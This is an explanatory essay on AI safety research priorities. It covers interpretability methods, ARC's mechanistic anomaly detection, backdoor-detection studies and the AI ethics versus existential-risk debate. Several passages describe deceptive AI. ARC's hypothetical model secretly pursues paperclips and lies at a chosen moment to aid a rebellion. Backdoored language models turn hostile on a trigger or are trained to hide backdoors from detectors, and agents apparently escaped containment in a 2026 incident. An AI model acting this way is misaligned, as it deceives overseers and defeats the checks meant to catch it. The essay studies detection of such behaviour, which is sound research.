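Researchers also used autoencoders to find components that are active when a model recognises a person or thing it knows facts about. Steering with these components made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline questions it could have answered. But when Anthropic tried to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direction taken from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as anything from an autoencoder.

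DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. It suspected that the field had put too much into the method, though it didn't call the method useless. Nanda supervised *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent. Still, they are a good reason to test a method against simple alternatives early. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* makes a related call for results beyond understanding, and its checklist includes beating standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning.

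### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, gave two reasons to defend the older programme of trying to understand networks fully.

The first is that it would make a model's behaviour much easier to understand when several explanations fit, as they might if the model were scheming. He compares this to fixing a program. A programmer can add commands that print values, but each value gives her little information, and together they may mislead her. With a debugger, she can watch the program run and may discover that she had several things wrong from the start.

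His second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. If they only know that it works, it could fail without warning.

Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but he thinks the ambitious programme can provide its own feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a component is active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also delete everything outside the mechanism they have identified and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so for now researchers use weaker ones.

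Researchers have made progress in explaining simple model behaviours. In 2022, researchers explained one such behaviour with a mechanism of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, and he accepts that this approach can't itself scale to the most advanced models.

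DeepMind's team does not object to ambitious research as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by what it lets researchers do on tasks. The team also questions how well the resulting understanding would carry over to new kinds of model, since much existing interpretability work has not. A commenter on Gao's post went further and doubted that full understanding is possible. The commenter argued that models absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind, and that being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

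I think Gao's first reason is the harder one to answer, because it concerns models that pass every behavioural test people can think of. Another commenter added that pragmatic methods can only become so useful if, as Amodei worries, models may learn to get past the tools. A deeper understanding might hold up better. But the same commenter would call a line of work promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind's team doesn't want to count on having ten years.

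### Newton, Galileo and the next researcher

The best-known objection in the comments on DeepMind's post came from someone other commenters call Richard. He argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from the most important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

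Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case. Venetian glassmakers around 1600 made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo used such lenses to improve the telescope, showed Venice's senators distant ships through it, and got his salary doubled. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a comparable chance to learn what thinking is.

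A reader pointed out that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day, and Bau agreed and added more about them to his essay. But the corrected story is still about a success. People don't write essays about those who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing, so it is hard to tell from such cases how often curiosity leads to a discovery.

DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. It argues that because many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, the field probably has too much of it, so an additional researcher should lean towards pragmatism. This would be compatible with everything Richard says about Newton. But the team admits it has trouble telling whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

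Curiosity also plays a large role in the DeepMind team's own favourite examples. The steering work on Sonnet 4.5, by Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic, began when somebody wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks valuable as a final check but not much help along the way. A project he supervised on the personality of AI assistants went on for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced anything interesting, and a strict two-week limit might have ended it. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that most researchers have neither advantage. If so, the time limit is advice for a typical researcher rather than a general rule about how discoveries happen.

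### When the proxy takes over

Google DeepMind admits that proxy tasks, like any measure, can mislead people who try too hard to improve their results on them. For example, a lie detector might do very well on a test because the models in it write something like "I should lie now" in their reasoning, but miss a model that deceives strategically without writing such things. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which success on the proxy might not mean progress on the real goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal. It thinks some problems have no good proxy yet, and that in those cases researchers should usually wait.

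*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the problem more exactly. Success on a proxy is informative only to the extent that it rules out explanations that would solve the proxy but fail on the real goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks her new lie detector has a 20% chance of detecting deception itself. A detector that can do this would pass her test 95% of the time, and one that only spots confessions would pass 90% of the time. If hers passes, her confidence should rise only to about 21%. Now suppose she removes the confessions from the test, so that a real detector passes 80% of the time and a shallow one 20%. A pass should then raise her confidence from 20% to 50%, because the harder test rules out most shallow detectors.

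The blogger yogesh raises a different worry in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026). He argues that interpretability research is judged both on how well it helps people understand a model and on how much it improves some safety measure, and that in practice the second standard displaces the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but the results have to compete with those of methods that skip it. Research survives by winning that comparison, so the surviving work may not be the work that taught people the most.

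His example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. They use one language model to describe another's activations in words. The developers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things that aren't there. A monitoring team could find such a tool useful without knowing whether its descriptions are accurate.

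DeepMind's team would say that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment, for example, the task was to discover what a model was really trying to do. A claim about a mechanism can also produce a testable prediction. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting it should make the model comply. These points answer much of the objection, but they don't apply to understanding that yields no test for many years, which is the kind researchers in the ambitious programme are betting on.

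### Use-inspired basic research

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares this dispute to an older one in economics about whether basic or applied science does more for innovation. It adopts Donald Stokes's argument that research can aim at both use and understanding. Stokes's model was Louis Pasteur, who worked on practical problems such as spoiled wine and helped to found microbiology. Interpretability researchers would likewise start from a practical problem and try to understand it deeply. Ideally, their solutions would generalise, and they would know where those solutions should and shouldn't work.

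That last part goes beyond what DeepMind's method requires. In the misleading-cue example, a researcher following the pragmatic approach could stop once she had shown that deleting the concept's directions kept the model from learning the cue and that simpler methods failed. In use-inspired research, she would go on to ask why the deletion worked, and whether it would still work if the model also stored the concept somewhere she hadn't looked. The answers would help anyone who has to rely on the method in an untested system, which is the use both Gao and DeepMind's team ultimately have in mind.

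It would also take time that she could spend on another problem, and the proposal doesn't change that. DeepMind's team would probably want her to set a deadline, while Gao would probably want her to continue past it if the explanation was getting clearer. Barez and colleagues, who review both programmes and several others, regard how to divide resources between them as an open, non-technical question.

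## The case for aiming directly at long-term risk

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that was working mainly on theory in 2022. He doesn't object to testing long-term research on today's models, but he argued in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, a short post from December 2022, that people should keep the problem he is trying to solve separate from what companies currently do with the results.

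He uses "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He works on it mainly because he thinks that without it, AI is reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at around 10–20%.

Present systems are misaligned in the same sense. ChatGPT, which had come out two weeks earlier, often made up facts and defended them when a user objected. Christiano thought that practising on such failures could help researchers avoid much worse ones. He was especially interested in training models to be honest, because honesty will probably be harder to achieve and more important once people can't check a model's answers.

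He worried that if companies used alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and people held these chatbots up as the field's great successes, anyone who found them irritating might turn against alignment as a whole. In his view, solving alignment would let each developer decide whether its systems write sexual content or comment on politics, and different developers could make different choices. He has opinions about those choices but doesn't think it is his job as an alignment researcher to promote those opinions. He does want to push developers not to release systems that have a significant risk of killing everyone.

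Some comments on the post support his view. One person complained that alignment had turned into making AI express the correct politics, and asked whether anybody still cared about extinction. Another said that users were angry when the company Stability AI retrained its image generator on data without sexual images, and that they knew of somebody who had bought a machine with four expensive AI chips just to train a different version. These are only anecdotes, but they count against the argument that near-term work wins allies, since it can also put people off.

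Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, replied with three reasons for long-term researchers to emphasise near-term applications. He thought these researchers caused far more hostility by ignoring near-term work than companies did by making dull chatbots. Casper and Christiano both relied mostly on personal impressions, and both could be right, since they could be describing hostility from different groups, fairness researchers and chatbot users.

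Christiano also used this distinction to decide which research to fund. In *AI alignment topics*, a note to people seeking funding, he asked for projects on the existential risk from AI having irreversible unintended effects "rather than causing short-term problems". He wanted the projects to advance alignment more than they advanced AI in general. He expected most of the money to go to unusual topics or to researchers with unusual backgrounds, though he wouldn't reject a project for being too traditional.

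### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano and Casper then argued about a line of research that ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* had set out a few weeks earlier. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Suppose a model very accurately predicts what the cameras in a vault will see over the next hour, and it predicts that they will show the diamond kept there. The diamond may still be there, or a thief may have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras. Nobody can tell which from the predicted pictures, because they are the same either way.

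ARC proposes collecting cases in which the diamond certainly stayed put, and working out from the model's internals why it predicts a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, the detector checks whether it does so for the same reason.

More abstractly, let f(x) be a number that the model computes from an input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference

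f(x*) − E[f]

the normal reasons can account for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC is looking for unusual processing, which is a different thing, because a model can treat an ordinary-looking input abnormally or a very strange input in the usual way.

The long-term use is catching a deceptive model. ARC imagines a model that secretly wants as many paperclips as possible. In training it predicts videos accurately because it has concluded it must to survive. Once in use, it gives false answers at a chosen moment to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model would be active both times, but ARC hopes the mechanism behind the answers would differ enough for a detector to flag. The developers could then shut the system down and retrain it on that case, provided a temporary shutdown wasn't itself catastrophic.

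In 2022 this was far from a working tool. ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and was spending about a third of its research time looking for one.

### Would it help a self-driving car?

Christiano agreed with most of what Casper had written. He thought some near-term uses of alignment might be a top priority for people who want to do good, and that helping people who use AI today was worthwhile, partly to learn from the difficulties they run into. But he used anomaly detection to illustrate how the overlap between near-term and long-term work can be misleading.

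If people thought he meant the sort of anomaly detection that is best at preventing car crashes, they would judge his work by the wrong standard. Many of his technical decisions would look very odd, and trying to satisfy a reviewer who had car crashes in mind would push the research off course. Other people might like the work more because of the misunderstanding, and he felt it would be somewhat dishonest to benefit from that. He saw the same danger in work on human preferences and regulation. His research is about very simple preferences, such as not being killed, so somebody who hopes it will capture the subtleties of human values will misjudge it. He expects the regulations needed for catastrophic AI risk to be extremely different from those needed for discrimination or autonomous weapons.

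Casper was surprised that an anomaly detector could be useful for a superintelligence but not for a car, and asked why. Christiano said ARC mostly had two problems in mind. One is a model that understands the world so differently from people that it answers their questions by predicting what a person would say instead of what is true. This could be disastrous if the model has a plan that would fool people permanently. It is unlikely to matter much for cars, because engineers can find out what was actually on the road, and a car probably doesn't understand the physical world so differently from people. The other problem is evaluation awareness.

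He added that self-driving cars have much more pressing problems than the two ARC was working on. ARC was doing theory because those two might be hard to study experimentally until shortly before they became catastrophic. If the aim were to make cars reliable, the obvious question would be why ARC didn't just find the failures that cause the most trouble and fix those. Another participant pointed out that making cars reliable and solving ARC's problems require different kinds of precision. ARC's approach might reveal whether a car understands that it is on the road, but not whether it is driving a little more riskily than a person would.

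Casper still expected anything that finds a treacherous model's hidden bug to find ordinary bugs too, whether it was an interpretability tool, a probe or a deliberate attempt to make the model fail.

Christiano largely conceded the point about the last method, adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers then train the model on those inputs. He thought it quite plausible to present this work as a way to make current systems reliable, because it is promising for that purpose and people might also want to apply it to future systems. But he thought this framing might still mislead an evaluator.

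By this point Casper and Christiano disagreed less than it seemed. Christiano also hoped that ARC's methods would solve more problems than the two he had described, and ARC predicts in its post that a successful method would apply "extremely broadly". So Casper's claim is mainly about finished tools, while Christiano's is mainly about how to judge a programme that hasn't produced one yet. A car company, for example, might value the eventual detector highly and still be right not to fund the ten years of theory that led to it.

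People who work on cars had already built monitors that sound rather like ARC's. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that records which neurons near a network's output are active when the network correctly classifies training images. It raises an alarm when a new image produces a pattern that isn't on record. In the paper's example, the network misclassifies a scooter as a car, but the monitor detects that the pattern is new.

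But a monitor in a car must rarely raise false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) gives 1% as an example of too high a rate for autonomous driving. If a car checked ten images a second (an invented figure), a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds. An auditor checking 10,000 records of a model's behaviour at the same rate would get about 100 false alarms, but her staff could read them all, and she would worry far more about missing the one real case.

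But ARC can't ignore false alarms either. A researcher who has since left the organisation expects its detector to go off whenever a thief brings a slightly unfamiliar drill, because the diamond would then have stayed safe for a slightly unfamiliar reason. The makers of driving monitors have much the same trouble telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. Casper's case for learning from near-term applications is strongest here, although the two fields share a problem rather than a tool that one could simply adopt from the other.

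### Detectors built since 2022

ARC suggested planted backdoors as a practice problem because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms and make it easy to tell whether a detector works. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) took up the suggestion in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* and built one method for both images and text.

They begin with a small set of trusted inputs. They make many small random changes to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and record how its loss, a measure of error, goes up and down on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. In the simplest version, the score for a new input x is

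the average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ loss(z), loss(x) ]

where the correlation is taken across all the changed copies of the model. Nobody knows the right answer for x, so the loss on x measures how far each copy departs from the original model's own answer. A low score means that no trusted input explains what the model is doing.

Keenan and colleagues tested defences for image models with backdoors, using a rating from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalises damage to normal performance. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. On the traffic-sign dataset, their method scored 0.94 and the best rival scored 0.90.

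They then tested language models, including one they had trained to turn hostile whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors that read activations scored 0.76. They also trained a model to hide its backdoor from such detectors, and their method detected that backdoor perfectly.

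*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports less success with a range of other detectors. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when another group did. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with correct answers, then had to detect the faulty rule on hard questions. Some did very well, especially on arithmetic, but none worked on every model and task. On one of the two models, average scores for non-arithmetic subjects were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

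In the original version of this test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every abnormal one contained the name Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that Alice was missing. Johnston and colleagues used sixteen names for each kind of prompt, and the detectors did worse on most tasks. They concluded that the technique might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses, which would include both cars and superintelligence, would probably need better detectors and better tests.

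*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) appears to be the first paper to apply sparse autoencoders to models that turn raw sensor data directly into driving decisions. It finds the resulting components useful for improving the models and steering their behaviour.

So techniques do transfer between cars and chatbots, as Casper expected. But a team that only wanted fewer crashes would probably have started with glare, rain and odd vehicles rather than hidden backdoors. Keenan and colleagues' method also has to run the model several times for each input and compute how the loss responds to its weights, which is a drawback in a car that may need to brake at once. They chose backdoors because nobody can reliably obtain models that deceive people of their own accord. A reviewer who doesn't know this could miss the point of the experiments and reasonably find them strange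 as road-safety research, which is the misunderstanding that Christiano feared.

### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written for people trying to do as much good as they can, has a more general argument for aiming at one thing. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor answers that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor should be surprised, and she may suspect that Oliver just likes opera.

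Lewis doesn't assume that the two aims conflict. Good things often go together, and a fast runner can probably throw further than the average person. But the fastest runner in the world is very unlikely to be the best thrower, partly because, although getting fit improves both abilities, someone at the very top has trained for one at the expense of the other.

Even without trade-offs, chance would probably make the fastest runner and the best thrower different people. Throwing depends on other things besides the fitness it shares with running, and among the many people who run nearly as fast, somebody will probably have more of those other things. For the same reason, the tennis players with the fastest serves aren't the best players, although a fast serve helps.

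The same option is more likely to be best for both aims when there are few to choose from. If Oliver and Eleanor could only give to the opera or punch people in the face, it would be no surprise if giving to the opera were better for both aims. Overlap is also more likely when the aims are very closely related. For example, the best sprinter over 100 metres may well be the best over 200. Having a few options that are far better than the rest helps too, because the best option for one aim then has fewer close rivals that could beat it on the other.

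Research projects don't fit these conditions very well. There are very many possible projects, and the exchange about cars suggests that present and long-term benefits are only loosely related. However, projects may well differ enormously in value, which would make a coincidence somewhat less surprising.

Lewis lists some signs that people are defending what they already wanted to do. Somebody who has always supported charities for the global poor, for example, becomes convinced that the far future matters most, then concludes that those same charities are the best way to help it. Such people usually point out some long-term benefits of fighting poverty and add that direct work on the far future is very speculative. But the long-term effects of fighting poverty are speculative too, and nobody has checked which is more so. Nor does anybody explain why fighting poverty is a better indirect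 way to help the far future than all the others.

Another sign is that nothing changes within the chosen cause. If the main reason to support animal charities is now their effect on the far future, it would be odd if the charities with the best long-term effects were exactly those that do most for animals today. Similarly, suppose a researcher who works on explaining AI credit decisions comes to believe that existential risk matters most. She might still have good reasons to study explanations. But if she continues exactly the same project, with the same models and measure of success, she should wonder whether her new belief has influenced her choice of work.

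None of this proves anybody wrong. Oliver could be biased and still be right about the opera, and Lewis admits to having made the same sort of argument for fighting global poverty himself. People also get asked to defend the cause they work on, as the head of a charity pointed out in reply to him, so they can seem more one-sided than they are. And suspicion should apply in both directions. Somebody who loves abstract theory and concludes that abstract theory is humanity's best hope has found a convenient answer too. (One reader of Lewis proposed another example, the claim that building enormous language models is good for AI's capabilities and also the best thing for safety.)

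This suspicion doesn't apply to weaker claims of overlap. It would be remarkable if a vegan diet were the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. It is much more believable that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, worse for taste, and still the best choice overall. Similarly, the claim that explainability helps users and is also pretty good for long-term safety needs only ordinary evidence. Lewis's objection applies to the claim that explainability is the best choice at the margin for both. Casper didn't claim this. He granted that if reducing present harms were the only reason for near-term work, it would be very worthy but probably not among the most effective things to do.

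Another reader used the vegan case to argue that a common cause can make overlap less surprising. Animals spend much of their energy on moving and thinking instead of growing meat. This one fact explains why meat takes more land and water and causes more emissions. Amodei argues for interpretability in the same way, tracing a bank's problems and an auditor's to the same lack of understanding. Even if he is right, the best next step may differ for the bank and the auditor.

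Someone who wants to reduce both near-term harm and long-term risk doesn't have to find one project that does both. The economist Jan Tinbergen held that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many policies as targets. A foundation could pay one team to fix a harmful product and another to work on deceptive AI. This doesn't help a researcher with only one career, but it weakens the argument that people who care about both aims should choose projects that serve both.

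### Choosing one project out of a hundred

Lewis allows an exception in a note to his essay. Some results are so hard to forecast that a proxy does better than a direct estimate. The better choice is whichever correlates more strongly with the true result, and it may be possible to combine the two. The calculation below, which is not his, illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a funder can pay for one of 100 projects and cares only about long-term value. Assume that this value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. On average, the best of 100 projects will be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The funder can't observe long-term value. She sees only a signal whose correlation with it is c, where 0 means that the signal is useless and 1 that it is perfect. If the signal is normally distributed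 as well and she picks the project with the highest signal, the long-term value she can expect is

c × 2.51

She gets less than 2.51 because the project with the highest signal probably owes some of its position to luck.

Now give her two signals. One is present payoff, meaning how much the project would help today's users. The other is a direct forecast of how much it would lower long-term risk. If their errors are independent, the best combination of the two has a correlation C with long-term value, where

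C² = Q / (1 + Q) and Q = c₁²/(1 − c₁²) + c₂²/(1 − c₂²)

With correlations of 0.3 for payoff and 0.5 for the forecast, Q is about 0.43 and C is about 0.55. The table gives the expected long-term value for this case and for one where the forecast is much worse than the payoff.

| Correlation of payoff | Correlation of forecast | Value if she chooses by payoff | Value if she chooses by forecast | Value if she uses both |
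|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

In the first case, a funder who chooses by payoff gets two fifths less than she would have by following the forecast. Her choice is still well above average, but about 29 of the other 99 projects would have been better, compared with about 17 if she had followed the forecast. The project with the highest payoff is the best long-term project only about 5% of the time. With two projects, it would be the better one 60% of the time, which is why Lewis puts so much emphasis on the number of options.

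The order reverses in the second case. A long-termist who believed those correlations held should mostly choose what helps people now, even if she gave those people no weight.

Using both signals is best in each case, but the calculation overstates the benefit of combining them because it assumes their errors are independent. If a researcher's enthusiasm makes her overrate both the present and the future benefits of her project, the two signals partly repeat each other. In the first case, the signals would correlate at only 0.15 if their errors were independent. If they correlated at 0.6, near-term payoff would add nothing to the forecast.

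So the dispute depends largely on how good direct forecasts are, which nobody has measured. Christiano can say exactly which failure he wants to prevent and why a tool that works on cars might miss it, so his forecasts contain information that near-term success doesn't provide. But experts in the field have made poor forecasts, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. The proxy tasks that changed the team's mind are a third kind of evidence, besides forecasts and near-term success. Researchers can design a proxy task to resemble the long-term problem, so it may well be more informative than sales or user satisfaction.

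The correlations can also change once people act on them. Suppose a funder notices that projects that help today's users have often turned out well for long-term safety, so she announces that she will fund whatever helps users most. Applicants will then rework their proposals to help users more, and some will drop the parts that mattered only for the long term. Near-term payoff would then become a worse guide to long-term safety. She would do better to keep asking for lower long-term risk and treat a working product as one piece of evidence of the researchers' competence.

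## The case for putting present harms first

In those calculations, a project's benefit to people today counted only as evidence of its long-term value. Many people who work on the problems of unfair, unreliable or unaccountable AI see that benefit as reason enough to do the work. Their field, usually called AI ethics, covers issues such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy.

Their best-known statement is a reply to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter in a reply published three days later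 by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media. But they thought the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and misinformation, and a few people gain ever more power. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine look responsible, when the people who build it should answer for what it does.

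So the dispute is partly about who should make decisions about AI. The four did not want to leave those decisions to technology executives, or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. They also denied that society has to adapt to whatever companies build, since regulation can change what gets built. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

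Other critics have made similar points. *Nature*'s editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions why existential risk should count as the most important risk, and asks whose livelihood is at stake in that fear. It argues that the sort of misinformation Kenya had before language models could do much more damage in poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* criticises an open letter signed by executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because it calls for guardrails without saying who should pay for them or giving anyone specific duties.

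### Why being useful practice is not enough

Someone with these views has reason to be wary of a long-term researcher who offers to help. Suppose she studies a lender's biased model because it is a good way to test her tools. Once the tools work, she may move on while the lender keeps using the model. The people the lender turns down need somebody to stay until it changes its procedure. It might also be best for them if the lender stopped using the model, but she would learn very little from that.

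*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives long-term researchers a better reason to keep working on present harms. It argues that these harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might handle a deadly pandemic badly. On this argument, researchers need to reduce the harm as well as learn from it. But the paper proposes mechanisms without estimating how much they matter, and someone who simply thinks it is wrong to refuse people loans unfairly doesn't need such an estimate.

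Almost everyone in this debate agrees that present harms matter, but that alone doesn't rank them above a possible catastrophe. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly with AI safety, argues that the ranking depends heavily on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, moving money to present harms is an easy choice, but if the risk is real, trying to silence the people working on it is a serious mistake. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments that it is real.

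The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made it harder to call every worry about uncontrolled AI hypothetical. But DAIR's point about responsibility applies to it too, because a company built the agents involved, chose the test and failed to contain them.

### A refused loan and a hidden goal

Explainability shows how far the two aims can differ in practice. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and lends to anyone who scores at least 60 out of 100. An applicant scores 52. A useful explanation would tell her that a clerk followed the model's recommendation, which was based mainly on two missed payments and her short time in her job. She might then notice that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name. If the bank confirms that she would have scored 63 without it, she has good grounds for an appeal.

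An auditor who suspects that a powerful model has a hidden goal would learn almost nothing from the letter explaining a loan decision to an applicant, because the model could give accurate reasons for a million such decisions before acting on that goal. The auditor's findings would help the applicant just as little, because a model with no hidden goals can still use a wrong payment record.

The solutions differ as well. The bank could replace its model with a simple points system that applicants can check with a calculator, which might serve them better than years of research on the old model. The auditor can't replace the model she has to assess. The applicant also needs the bank to explain its decision, while the auditor may want to keep her methods secret so that nobody trains the model to pass her tests.

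The overlap is greater with a regulator who suspects that the bank's model infers people's ethnicity from their postcodes. Like the auditor, she is looking for something that no single decision would reveal, and a probe might help her find it.

European law mainly addresses the applicant's problem. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing if they don't know how an algorithm reached them. BEUC had campaigned for a right to an explanation, which is now in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

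The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out several conditions for the right. An organisation must have based its decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the right does not cover listed systems that help to run critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

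A bank could probably satisfy this without any research on its model's internal computations. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and other laws can make exceptions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that the practical effect may be limited because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

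It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay doesn't obviously cover Article 86, because those duties are in Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for that are also in Chapter III. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect the bank to dispute it.

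### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Critics such as DAIR also claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into causal steps and questions them. In one version, the talk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting faster development made more people worry about existential risk. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made them prominent.

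Häggström points out that the effect could go either way. Suppose attention to existential risk rises by *a*, and attention to all of AI's harms together rises by *g*. Attention to present harms then changes by

g − a

If the total is fixed, *g* is zero and present harms lose as much attention as existential risk gains. But if newspapers print 50 more articles about AI's harms, including 20 more about extinction (invented numbers), then they print 30 more about present harms.

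He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that various measures of attention and money for AI ethics rose substantially in the rest of the year after the pause letter. This doesn't show that the letter helped, since GPT-4 came out at about the same time. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of dealing with AI ethics problems.

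*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a uniform *New York Times* style.

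Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the number of tests. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

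| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. This could easily be a fluke, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, about three or four would still pass that threshold by chance before any adjustment. The drop also didn't reappear in the larger Study 3, though the unadjusted P value there (0.45)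 is compatible with a drop of up to roughly 0.2 points.

In every group in Study 3, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes this to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

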